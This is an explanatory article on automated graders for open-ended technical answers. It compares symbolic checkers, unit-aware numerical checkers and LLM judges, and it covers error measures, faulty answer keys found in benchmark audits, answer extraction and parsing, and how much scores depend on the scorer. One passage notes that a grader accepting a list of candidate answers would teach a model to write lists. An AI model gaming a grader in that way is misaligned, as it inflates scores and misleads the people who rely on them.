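# Automated grading of open-ended technical answers: symbolic checkers, unit-aware numerical checkers and LLM judges

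## What an automated grader has to decide, and the two ways it can be wrong

An automated grader is a program that scores a free-form answer to a question, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The answer may come from a student using an online homework system or from an AI model working through a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. In technical subjects, the answer is typically a formula, a quantity with a unit, or a sentence. To judge it, the grader normally has a reference answer, or key, which is the answer or set of answers that the question's author declares correct.

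Automated graders produce the accuracy figures that teachers and AI developers report. They also supply the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that makes a language model more likely to produce the kinds of answers the grader accepts. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, notes that the same programs are used for both purposes, so a single defect can distort both a published score and a model's training.

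### Why the questions are free-form

Multiple choice would make grading trivial, but it changes what students have to do. Sangwin (2012), in *Computer Aided Assessment of Mathematics Using STACK*, objected that solving an equation from scratch is a different task from checking whether each option solves it. Similarly, a student asked to factorise a polynomial can multiply out the options to find the one that matches, instead of factorising it.

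Language models can take a cruder shortcut, which is to guess the right option from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark where guessing earns 25%, and 41% on the harder MMLU-Pro, where guessing earns 10%. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove models use such cues when they can see the question. But they also graded one model on the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, using both multiple-choice and free-form answers. The multiple-choice scores barely agreed with a check of the free-form answers (0.26 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect), and in 85% of the grading errors the model received credit it did not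 deserve.

### A running example

A ball falls from rest through 1.2 m. What is its speed when it reaches the ground?

With air resistance ignored, the potential energy the ball loses equals the kinetic energy it gains, so the speed is √(2gh), where h is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. The key is therefore √(2gh), or 4.85 m/s with g = 9.81 m/s². Eight responses will recur in later sections:

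- (2gh)^(1/2)
- 4.85 m/s
- 17.5 km/h
- 485 cm/s
- 4.90 m/s, from someone who took g = 10 m/s²
- 4.85, with no unit
- 4.85 m/s²
- "about 5 m/s"

The simplest grader compares the response with the key character by character. Only one of the eight responses matches either form of the key, but most physics teachers would accept more than one.

Chandak and colleagues describe grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. String comparison does this reliably only when the set has a single member, but a formula has infinitely many equivalent forms and a sentence has too many paraphrases to list. *A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy* (Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin, 2010) points out that even a student subtracting 5 from 12 might type 7, 07 or +7, and that a + b and b + a are the same sum.

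Mismatches like these occur in real grading data. *TinyV* (2025), a study of correct answers that checkers had rejected, reports one case where the key was "f(x) = 2 x" and the response was "f(x)=2x", and another where the key contained the interval (3, +∞) and the response contained (3, ∞). But a looser comparison can accept wrong answers. A grader that ignored units would treat 4.85 m/s, 4.85 and 4.85 m/s² as the same answer.

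### Three families of method

A symbolic checker tests whether two formulas, the response and the key, are mathematically equal. Most use a computer algebra system (CAS), software such as SymPy or Maxima that manipulates formulas exactly. Some can also check the response's form. For example, STACK, a university assessment system, can report separately whether an expression is equivalent to the teacher's and whether it is factorised.

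A unit-aware numerical checker takes a number and its unit, a reference quantity and a tolerance band. It passes the answer if it falls within that band around the reference value and fails it otherwise. Symbolic and numerical checkers are both rule-based, meaning they extract, parse and compare answers with fixed code and no language model. Rule-based checkers vary widely in capability. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) contrasts one that does little more than match strings with two others, Qwen-Math and Hugging Face's Math-Verify, that interpret formulas written in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language of mathematics.

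An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to assess answers. It outputs text, and a few lines of code extract the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish three set-ups: the judge picks the better of two responses (pairwise judging), scores a single response, or is also given a reference solution. The third, reference-based judging, is the important one for technical answers, because the model only has to decide whether the response matches the reference solution and need not solve the problem itself.

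### From homework systems to LLM judges

Sangwin traces computer marking to 1960, when a "grader" program checked students' code on punched cards. Its largest single run covered 106 programs. At the University of Rochester, Arnie Pizer and Mike Gage tried CAPA, a homework network from Michigan State University. According to the University of Rochester, it did not work well for mathematics. Among other restrictions, a CAPA problem could not have 0 as its answer. Pizer and Gage wrote their own system, WeBWorK, and Pizer taught the first course with it in autumn 1996. Its design assumed only that an answer was a string, which a small routine would turn into a 0 or a 1. The developers decided against using a computer algebra system, partly because most of their difficulties were in cleaning up what students typed. They compared functions by evaluating them at a few points. By June 2020, more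 than 1,300 institutions were using WeBWorK.

STACK (System for Teaching and Assessment using a Computer algebra Kernel) took the other route and is built around a CAS, Maxima. Sangwin developed the first version with Laura Naismith at the University of Birmingham in 2004, according to the University of Edinburgh (2019).

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem later and began with a simpler method. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, released 12,500 competition problems and scored models by exact match after code had rewritten each answer into a standard form. The code ignored spaces, treated units as optional, and counted 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. It helped that the answer keys were strictly formatted, with fractions in probabilities always in lowest terms and polynomials in decreasing order of degree.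 Hendrycks and colleagues judged that these rules caught nearly all equivalent answers. The missed answers mattered little at the time, because the best model they tested solved 6.9% of the problems. Rejecting a tenth of its correct answers would have lowered its score by less than one percentage point.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, added a symbolic comparison in SymPy after normalisation. Among the Minerva results graded with and without this step, the best rose from 42.2% to 43.4%, with no change in the model. For numerical answers to university science problems, the grading code deleted the unit before comparing the numbers, so a wrong unit did not affect the grade.

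Researchers began using LLM judges in 2023 to score open-ended conversation, which has no answer key. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. It did badly on mathematics, passing a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials built on ten questions. In at least one case, it could solve the problem when asked separately but made a mistake after reading the answers it was grading. Supplying a reference solution cut the failures to 3 in 20. The sample is tiny and the model is obsolete, but the finding that references help has held up. Chandak and colleagues, working with 2025 models, concluded that matching answers against a key had only recently become reliable enough to replace multiple choice.

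### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader that returns yes or no can mark a wrong answer correct (a false acceptance) or a correct answer wrong (a false rejection). Both errors do harm in a classroom. Bradford and colleagues rank passing a wrong answer among the most damaging things in teaching, and add that a class soon loses confidence when the teacher has to keep overruling the computer. In a benchmark, false acceptances raise a model's score and false rejections lower it. Because the two can partly cancel, a plausible total score is poor evidence that the grader works.

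Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and a careful human finds 600 of the answers correct. The invented counts below show how a fairly good automated grader might mark the same answers.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Answer is wrong | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

The false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that fail, 60 out of 600, or 10%. Recall is the share of correct answers that pass, 90%. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, 20 out of 400, or 5%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 540 out of 560, or about 96%.

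Precision has a weakness as a measure of the grader, because it also depends on whoever is answering. Give the same grader a weaker model with only 100 correct answers in 1,000. At the same error rates it accepts 90 of those and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, and precision drops to 67% although the grader has not changed. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend a statistic from medical testing, Youden's J:

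J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

For the grader in the table, J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85 with either model. A perfect grader has a J of 1. One that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and its verdicts carry no information. If J is negative, reversing the verdicts would improve them.

J also has a direct meaning for anyone comparing models. The score that a grader reports is made up of the correct answers it accepts plus the wrong ones it lets through, which works out as

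reported score = false-acceptance rate + J × true score

The stronger model's true score of 60% is measured as 56%, and the weaker model's true score of 10% is measured as 13.5%. The measured gap is 42.5 points, which is 0.85 times the true gap of 50. With a J of 0.5, the measured gap between any two models would be half the true gap.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can lead to choosing the wrong grader when one class of answer is rare. Collot and colleagues give an example from safety testing, in which two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses and only 8.3% contained one. Judge A found 76% of the violations and Judge B 57%, but B raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless responses. B therefore had the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, although A had the higher Youden's J, 0.61 to 0.49. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced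 accuracy (J rescaled to run from 0 to 1) found the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy. J weighs the two errors equally, which is not always appropriate. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that when the grader supplies a training reward, false acceptances tend to do more harm than false rejections at the same J.

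The review also reports error rates on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems. One rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Rule-based checkers tend to be too strict and LLM judges too lenient, though Gupta and Joshi cite a trained reward model that was too strict, with 2.0% false acceptances and 39.2% false rejections. Good results in mathematics do not necessarily carry over to other subjects. Rule-based checkers had a recall of 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics but only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions.

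This arithmetic assumes that a grader makes errors at the same rate for every model, but the rate will often differ between models. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop at the end of a formula could be enough to cause one. Real models do not produce these variants in the proportions Xin tested, so the figures are not error rates for any benchmark. Still, a model that usually ends its answers with a full stop could score below an equally able model that does not.

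Sometimes a grader reaches no verdict. One of Xin's four checkers crashed or gave up on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted all the rest. Most scoring scripts still have to record a result in such cases. The Minerva team recorded two answers as different if SymPy had not finished comparing them within five seconds, so a correct answer was rejected whenever the comparison took too long.

These rates all assume that someone has decided which answers are correct, which can be the hard part for technical questions. Bradford and colleagues distinguish mathematical correctness from what a teacher would accept. A student asked to factorise x² − 1 who writes 1 × (x² − 1) has given a mathematically correct answer without doing the factorisation the teacher wanted. In the ball example, whether 4.90 m/s belongs in the first or second row of the table depends on whether the question fixed a value for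 g, and the row for "about 5 m/s" depends on how much precision the question required. The person writing the question and its key has to make these decisions, because no comparison method can.

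## Writing the question and the answer key so that the answer can be checked

A more specific question would settle most of the disputes over the falling ball. It could add, "Ignore air resistance and take g = 9.81 m/s². Give the speed in m/s, to three significant figures." The answer is then 4.85, which needs no unit because the question specifies one. "About 5 m/s" is too imprecise, and 4.90 m/s comes from using the wrong value of g. The question's author still has to decide whether to accept 17.5 km/h, which is the correct speed but not in the requested unit.

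### The type of answer and its form

An answer can be a number, an expression, a set, an equation or a function, and each type needs its own comparison. For example, according to *Equivalence answer tests* in its documentation, STACK compares two sets by tidying up both and checking whether the resulting text is the same. It therefore treats {−√2/√3} and {−2/√6} as different, although both contain the same number, unless the question's author first converts them to a standard form.

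The question writer also has to specify the form of the answer. If a student expands (x + 1)² to x² + x + x + 1, the answer is equal to the original and expanded, which are separate properties, but the like terms have not been collected. Another student might write 2x + x² + 1, which collects the terms but doesn't put them in the usual order. Whether either answer deserves full marks depends on what the teacher wanted to test.

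STACK therefore has several degrees of "equal": identical in structure, identical apart from the order of terms, and algebraically equivalent. STACK's *Answer tests* lists separate tests for form, such as whether an expression is factored, expanded or in lowest terms. A question about expanding brackets needs both a test of equivalence and a test of form, because a student who just retyped (x + 1)² would pass the first.

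Benchmark authors usually care less about form, but research-level answers can be too complicated for a computer algebra system to compare. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents 71 challenges that more than 50 physicists wrote based on their own research. Each answer is a number, a symbolic expression or a Python function. The answer is a function when an expression would have too many equivalent forms or be too complicated for SymPy. The grader runs the model's function on test cases that the physicists chose to cover realistic values and edge cases. For the ball, a function that always returned 4.85 would pass at a height of 1.2 m and fail at any other height in the test cases.

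CritPt is also designed to make answers hard to guess. Physics problems often come out at 0, 1/2 or π, so it favors quantities with less familiar values. Where a yes-or-no question is unavoidable, it asks several related ones and gives credit only if all the answers are right. Any answer with several parts likewise gets credit only if every part is right.

### Conventions, precision and alternative answers

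Zhu and colleagues required every question to state its symbols, conventions and units, but some questions still had gaps. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 56 of the challenges. One challenge was to find the lowest energy of a standard model of a magnetic material to three decimal places, but it didn't give the energy formula. Physicists write this formula with either Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term is a product of two of them, so the two conventions' energies differ by a factor of four. The reviewer fixed the question by adding the formula.

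Signs cause similar trouble. In another question that Ansari and colleagues reviewed, the key gave the magnitude of an attractive force between the ends of a polymer. The model added a minus sign to show attraction, and the grader rejected its answer.

A question can state a convention without giving away the method. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) built AtmosCoder-Bench from 436 textbook problems. They deleted formulas and well-known constants from the questions, but restored them where the deletion made a question ambiguous. On the 169 problems affected, the strongest of four models scored 1.8 percentage points lower and a small model scored 18.5 points lower, so the supplied formulas had been helping the small model more.

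The author has to set the required precision too. CritPt's physicists chose a tolerance for each numerical answer according to how sensitive the calculation was. Exact results have to match to 12 significant digits, which allows only for rounding errors in computer arithmetic. If the number of significant figures is part of the task, the grader needs the text as the student typed it, because STACK's algebra system, for example, can drop trailing zeros and turn 4.90 into 4.9.

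When more than one convention is legitimate, the key can hold several answers. AtmosCoder-Bench stores a set of accepted values for each quantity, to allow for different signs or conventions. An answer a passes if at least one accepted value e satisfies

|a − e| / |e| ≤ 0.05

and a problem with several quantities passes only if all of them do. For the ball's velocity, the set could be {4.85, −4.85}, since the question doesn't say whether up or down is positive. This has a cost. The grader can no longer detect a real sign error, and because it checks each quantity separately, a response could switch conventions halfway through and still pass. Where a sentence in the question can fix the convention, that seems the better solution.

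### MedPhysBench and its shielding questions

Computing the answer key with code avoids arithmetic slips, but the code can still implement the wrong rule. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 language models on 600 calculations of the kind hospital physicists do, such as radiation doses and the thickness of shielding walls. Ten programs, called seeded generators, write the questions. Each uses a numbered random seed to draw realistic inputs, puts them in a question and computes the reference answer with code that implements a professional protocol. Reusing a seed reproduces the same question, and changing it makes a new one. A rule-based checker then converts units and accepts answers within a set tolerance of the reference, which is 1% for most generators.

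Before testing any model, Nusrat checked the answer key against a second program, written from the specification and the printed questions without looking at the original solving code. The two programs agreed to about one part in 10¹⁵ on 60,000 questions. In the process, Nusrat also found and rewrote five questions that allowed more than one defensible method.

One of the five concerned a wall that blocks two kinds of radiation, leakage from the treatment machine and scatter from the patient. A physicist works out the thickness needed for each. If the two are close, the "two-source rule" adds one half-value layer, the thickness that halves the radiation, to the larger figure. To remove an ambiguity, the rewritten question specified the half-value layer of whichever radiation needed the thicker wall. After the tests, Nusrat read the governing document, Report 151 of the US National Council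 on Radiation Protection and Measurements. In its worked examples where scatter needs the thicker wall, the added layer is the half-value layer for leakage, which is more penetrating. The error in the rewritten question changes the answer by more than the tolerance in 2 of the 20 hardest shielding questions.

The same questions did not give the use factor for patient scatter, which reflects how much of the time the beam points in a given direction. The answer key used 1, as in one of the report's equations. But the report's worked examples for scatter at 30° use 1/4, which makes the wall 4.8% to 27.9% thinner. Four of the 20 questions involve that angle.

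Nusrat then regraded the existing responses and found 12 answers, from six models, that the grader had marked wrong although they followed the report. Three used the report's version of the two-source rule, which contradicted an instruction in the question, so there is a case for rejecting them. The other nine took the use factor from the report's examples, and they are harder to fault because the question did not give one.

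The second implementation could not catch either problem, because both programs took every formula from the specification. Their agreement showed only that the code matched it. Published worked examples are a better test of whether the specification matches the protocol. Using the two-source rule as stated in the questions, MedPhysBench's code gave walls 1.3% thinner than those in two examples from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nusrat made that comparison only after the model tests, and could not find worked examples for six of the ten generators. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of applying written policies, where the program that generates the key and the replay meant to check it can share an error.

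Agreement between AI models has the same weakness. Ran and colleagues added an answer to their key only after models from three developers had derived it independently and an expert had worked through it again. On one hard problem, 27 of 48 test runs returned the same wrong value, which a majority vote would have put in the key. Partly for this reason, they checked answers against the textbook's printed solution wherever there was one.

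### How often questions and keys are faulty

Several groups audited well-known benchmarks in 2026 and found high error rates. Ansari and colleagues audited six physics benchmarks. For four of them, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-written questions, doctoral students reviewed only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. For the other two, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark (which covers condensed matter theory), specialists reviewed each selected question whether or not the model had passed it.

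Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all of HLE in *HLE-Verified*. Experts judged each question and answer, and several models attempted each question eight times as a cross-check. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to the faulty items, and a final group of experts chose between the repairs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used an AI-assisted review of its FrontierMath benchmark to flag problems for people to check. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure, in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, was 42%.

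Ran and colleagues relied mainly on models to audit AtmosSci-Bench, an earlier multiple-choice benchmark. They rejected a question template only if two auditor models both flagged it and two other models, working without the key, either agreed on an answer that differed from the key or contradicted each other. Twenty-one templates met these conditions, but two of them had correct keys in a different unit.

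| Benchmark | Audit | Reviewed | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics only | Ansari and colleagues | 98 failed questions out of 202 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | Ansari and colleagues | All 50 questions | 30 |
| CritPt | Ansari and colleagues | 56 of 70 challenges | 21 |
| HLE, all subjects | Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | All 350 problems | 135 corrected, 12 removed |
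| AtmosSci-Bench | Ran and colleagues | All 67 templates | 19 |

These counts mix wrong keys with ambiguous or incomplete questions. For CritPt, they include only problems with the questions, because the official answers are private. The reviewers' judgments are also less certain than the table may suggest. In the four benchmarks that doctoral students reviewed, two people checked 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56. But in 34 of those disagreements, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so both agreed that the model was not at fault.

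Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, found that 78% of the defects that lowered scores in SciCode, a benchmark of research-level scientific programming, took specialist physics or mathematics to detect, so proofreading would not have caught them. Each CritPt challenge took more than 40 hours of work, with several rounds of review, but Ansari and colleagues still found gaps in over a third of those they checked.

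Easier benchmarks have faulty answer keys too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical patterns in model responses to pick out suspicious questions for an expert to review. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, many keys treated percentage growth or depreciation as linear. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the properties of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest, so the method is an efficient way to choose which items experts should check first.

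An easier precaution is to have question authors write out a full solution. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) required one even though neither the models nor the graders would see it, and in several cases writing it exposed a mistake in the answer.

### The effect on the strongest models

Faulty keys matter most when models are good. Suppose a 1,000-question benchmark has 50 wrong keys, spread evenly, and no wrong answer matches a wrong key. A model that answers 600 questions correctly loses 30 marks to faulty keys, which is 7% of its answers marked wrong. A model that answers 980 correctly loses 49, which is 71%. The four best models on MedPhysBench scored between 99.3% and 100% and had nine answers marked wrong in total. Four of those nine followed the shielding report. Accepting all 12 answers that followed the report would raise six models' scores but would not change which pairs of models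 the benchmark can distinguish.

In the physics audits the effect was much larger, though some of the gains need careful interpretation. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 faulty questions. All 86 came from questions the model had failed in an earlier run, and nobody looked for faults among those it had passed. Dropping failures raises an average by itself. If the model had scored zero on those 86, removing them would have lifted its score to 82%. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model had often solved the dropped questions correctly, but the corrected score is still probably too high.

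On CritPt, the same model's score rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, and most of that rise came before anyone repaired a question. With the original wording, it scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges when an LLM judge compared its answers with the reviewers' own solutions. Ansari and colleagues attributed the gap to differences in grading. Without access to the official answers, they could not tell how much was due to wrong keys, an over-strict checker or a lenient judge.

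The cleanest comparison comes from CMT-Benchmark, where specialists reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. The same judge graded the answers before and after these changes, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The order of the models also changed. Kimi K3, an open model, led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 61.5% to 53.5% before the changes and trailed it by 84.2% to 85.2% afterwards.

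## Extracting the final answer and turning it into a formula

A sound answer key only helps if the grader compares it with the right part of the response. This is easy in homework systems, because students type their answers into a box. A language model usually writes out its reasoning, with the answer somewhere in the text. A rule-based checker has to find the answer, clean it up and parse it into a structured formula that software can compare with the key.

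### Finding the answer

Most checkers look for a marker that the prompt tells the model to use. In mathematics the usual one is `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that frames a formula. Another is a last line such as "Answer: 4.85". If the marker is missing, the checker tries looser patterns. For the word problems in GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) lists four patterns in order: a number after four hash signs, a boxed number, a number after "the answer is", and the last standalone number in the response. All four failed on fewer than 0.1% of responses. On MATH, where the answers are often formulas, most failures came from missing boxes rather than from the parser.

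An extractor that takes the last number in a response can miss the answer. If a response to the falling-ball question ends, "The speed is 4.85 m/s, taking g as 9.81," it would return 9.81. Local conventions for writing numbers also cause errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a scoring function for multilingual tests that recognises only a full stop as the decimal separator. A function like that could turn a German answer of 4,85 into 485.

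Searching the whole response for the reference answer would avoid these problems, but it would also accept some responses whose final answer is wrong. The final value can appear many times in a model's reasoning, in intermediate steps or abandoned attempts (*TERMINATOR*, 2026).

A checker needs its looser patterns more often for some models than for others. In *ABCD* (2026), a rule built around the words "answer is" worked on more than 95% of most models' outputs, but on only 70% to 80% of the outputs from two DeepSeek models. A manual check in *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) found no case where the looser patterns had picked up the wrong text.

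Some responses contain no usable answer, perhaps because the model ran out of tokens. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counts these as incorrect but records them separately from wrong answers. The separate count is useful because a low score with many extraction failures may have little to do with the model's mathematical ability.

Parser errors matter more in small benchmarks. In a competition with 30 problems, a parser error on one problem lowers the score by 3.3 percentage points. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) therefore built a tool for *MathArena*, a platform that tests models on new mathematics competitions. The tool flags suspiciously short outputs, parser errors, and correct answers in the reasoning that the parser missed. People then check the parser errors and missed answers by hand. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the platform now also prompts a model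 to restate its answer when the format is wrong.

### Responses with more than one answer

A model may box 4.90, correct the value of g it used, and then box 4.85. The second box is its final answer, so *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) extracts the last box. The code also has to count braces to find where the box ends. In `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, a search that stopped at the first closing brace would return `\frac{1`.

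A response that ends "4.85 m/s or 4.90 m/s" leaves the choice to the grader, so it should fail even though one of the values is right. Otherwise, someone who had narrowed the answer down to five equally likely values could guarantee a pass by listing all five, when picking one would succeed only a fifth of the time. If the grades were also used as a training reward, the model would learn to write lists.

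If the key is 4.85, a checker that takes only the last answer would pass "4.90 or 4.85" and fail "4.85 or 4.90". A better rule is to collect every answer in the final statement and pass the response only if all of them match the key. "√(2gh), which is 4.85 m/s" would still pass if the key holds both forms. The rule also depends on the type of answer the question calls for. "x = 1 or x = −1" is a complete solution of x² = 1, so the checker should treat it as a set with two members rather than as two attempts.

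### From text to a formula

Once the checker has the answer, it normalises the text, removing differences that do not affect the meaning. Typical rules delete spaces and the dollar signs that enclose LaTeX formulas, and replace `\dfrac` with `\frac`, which prints the same fraction at a different size. Such rules can also change the meaning of an answer. For example, deleting commas makes 1,000 match 1000 but turns the pair (1,2) into (12).

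The parser then builds an expression tree. For √(2gh), the top of the tree is a power whose two branches are the exponent, 1/2, and the product of 2, g and h. The first of the eight responses to the ball question, (2gh)^(1/2), produces the same tree, although it looks different as text.

To build the tree, the parser needs a grammar, a set of rules for the notation it can handle. The grammar in *latex2sympy2-extended 1.11.0* (Kydlíček, 2026) covers arithmetic, Greek letters, subscripts and common named functions, among other things. But LaTeX describes how a formula looks, which does not always determine what it means. For example, g(h + 1) could mean g multiplied by h + 1, or a function g applied to h + 1.

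The table below lists failures from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports them in its comparison of the leaderboard's old checker with its replacement.

| Answer | Old checker | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| "…is 14 + 7√2 inches, expressed in simplest radical form" | Found nothing | 7√2 + 14 |
| (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | Found nothing | Union of two intervals |
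| A 2 × 2 matrix of fractions | Found nothing | The matrix |
| 100% | Found nothing | 1 |
| 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | The equation |
| k = 1, where the key is 1 | Not equal | Equal |
| 0.333333, where the key is 1/3 | Not equal | Equal |

Most of these errors cause correct answers to be rejected, but the equation could have led the old checker to accept a wrong answer. If that checker processed the key in the same way, any equation ending in "= 0" would have matched the key.

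Whether some repairs are safe depends on the question and its answer key. Converting 100% to 1 is mathematically correct, but the result won't match a key that stores the percentage as 100 unless the comparison accepts both. Ignoring the "k =" in "k = 1" is safe if the question has one unknown, but if it has two, the checker could accept the right number for the wrong variable.

Physics answers can also fail to match for other reasons. Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026) re-graded 150 responses that a strict matcher had rejected in *PhysMent*, a benchmark where models carry out experiments in a simulator. In 37 of them, the right quantity had extra or unusual formatting around it, and in 15 the model had used another name for the right object, such as "2" for "object_2". Better extraction and normalisation could fix these 52 cases. The other 98 were rounding differences (35) and correct descriptions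 in different words (63), which the comparison step has to handle.

### Choosing a parser and preparing the key

Parsers differ enough to be worth testing on real outputs before use. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI compared five rule-based checkers while training its Skywork-OR1 models. The company first examined a small sample by hand and ruled out two of them. The Qwen2.5 checker lost information during parsing, reducing a² to a, and the PRIME project's checker sometimes stalled.

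They then ran the other three on a model's solutions to competition-style problems and compared the verdicts with human judgments. The original MATH checker and one from the DeepScaleR project made more errors of both kinds than Math-Verify. This supports the choice of Math-Verify, but they give no error rates, so the size of its advantage is unclear. They also warn that Math-Verify can still misjudge unusually formatted answers and problems with several answers.

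Their final reward function extracts the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it with Math-Verify, and accepts it if the resulting text is identical to the key. Otherwise, it wraps the key in `\boxed{}` and runs Math-Verify's full comparison.

He and colleagues call the wrapping crucial because parsing a bare key can change the formula. This is probably because Math-Verify's parser also extracts answers, by searching a long response for something that looks like one. Without a marker around `\sqrt{2gh}`, it could pick out only the 2. The checker in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* also wraps the key in LaTeX, and according to a comment in the code, the key must come first in the comparison. A simple safeguard is to run every key through the checker as if it were a response and inspect any that don't match themselves.

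### The effect on published scores

Replacing the checker on the Open LLM Leaderboard gave an early indication of how much answer extraction and parsing affect scores. The leaderboard's mathematics test used 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. Models had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", a format they had to infer from five examples in the prompt. In February 2025, Hugging Face used the new checker to re-score all 3,751 models ever submitted. On average, models received credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points.

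The gains varied widely between models. DeepSeek models almost tripled their scores, because the old checker could not extract the boxed answers they usually gave. Qwen models more than doubled theirs. The gains were largest in algebra, where answers are often sets or matrices, and a few models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra subsets. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places in mathematics. On the overall leaderboard, which combined several tests and is no longer active, the first four places stayed the same but many models rose by 200 places or more. The old rankings had partly measured whether a model copied a particular sentence.

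A more recent comparison separates the effect of extraction from the effect of comparing formulas. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a blog post from May 2026, scored the same outputs from two Qwen3 models in three ways. The models answered each problem eight times, using the 500 problems in MATH-500 and two years of AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year. The prompt told them to finish with a line beginning "Answer:", but they had been trained to put the answer in a box, and many responses had only the box.

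The strictest scorer searched the last 300 characters for an "Answer:" line, normalised what it found and compared it with the key as text. The second did the same but looked for a box if there was no such line. The third, Math-Verify with its default settings, used SymPy to test whether two formulas were equal.

| Accuracy (%) | "Answer:" line, text match | Line or box, text match | Math-Verify |
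|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00 | 73.33 | 75.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 65.42 | 66.67 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08 | 76.67 | 80.00 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 68.75 | 70.42 |

On MATH-500, searching for boxed answers raised the smaller model's score by 59.60 points, and switching to Math-Verify added another 18.20. The choice of scorer also changed the ranking, with the larger model ahead under the strictest scorer and behind under the other two.

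The 59.60-point shift comes entirely from answer extraction. Gupta and Joshi cite extraction shifts of up to 10 points on MATH, and this one is probably so much larger because the prompt conflicted with the models' training.

The post attributes the 18.20 points to symbolic comparison, although that step also replaced the extractor. The AIME results suggest the attribution is mostly right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so symbolic comparison makes little difference, and the switch to Math-Verify raised those scores by only 1.25 to 3.33 points. If the new extractor helped by a similar amount on MATH-500, most of the 18.20 points came from recognising equivalent formulas. The post's examples of equivalent formulas include 0.5 for 1/2, 2√2 for √8, and x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)².

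The last of these would be a false acceptance if the question had asked for a factorised answer. The post counts all of Math-Verify's new acceptances as correct and does not measure false acceptances. The model's true accuracy is therefore probably much closer to 96.35% than to 18.55%, but the higher figure has not been verified.

### When training changes the format

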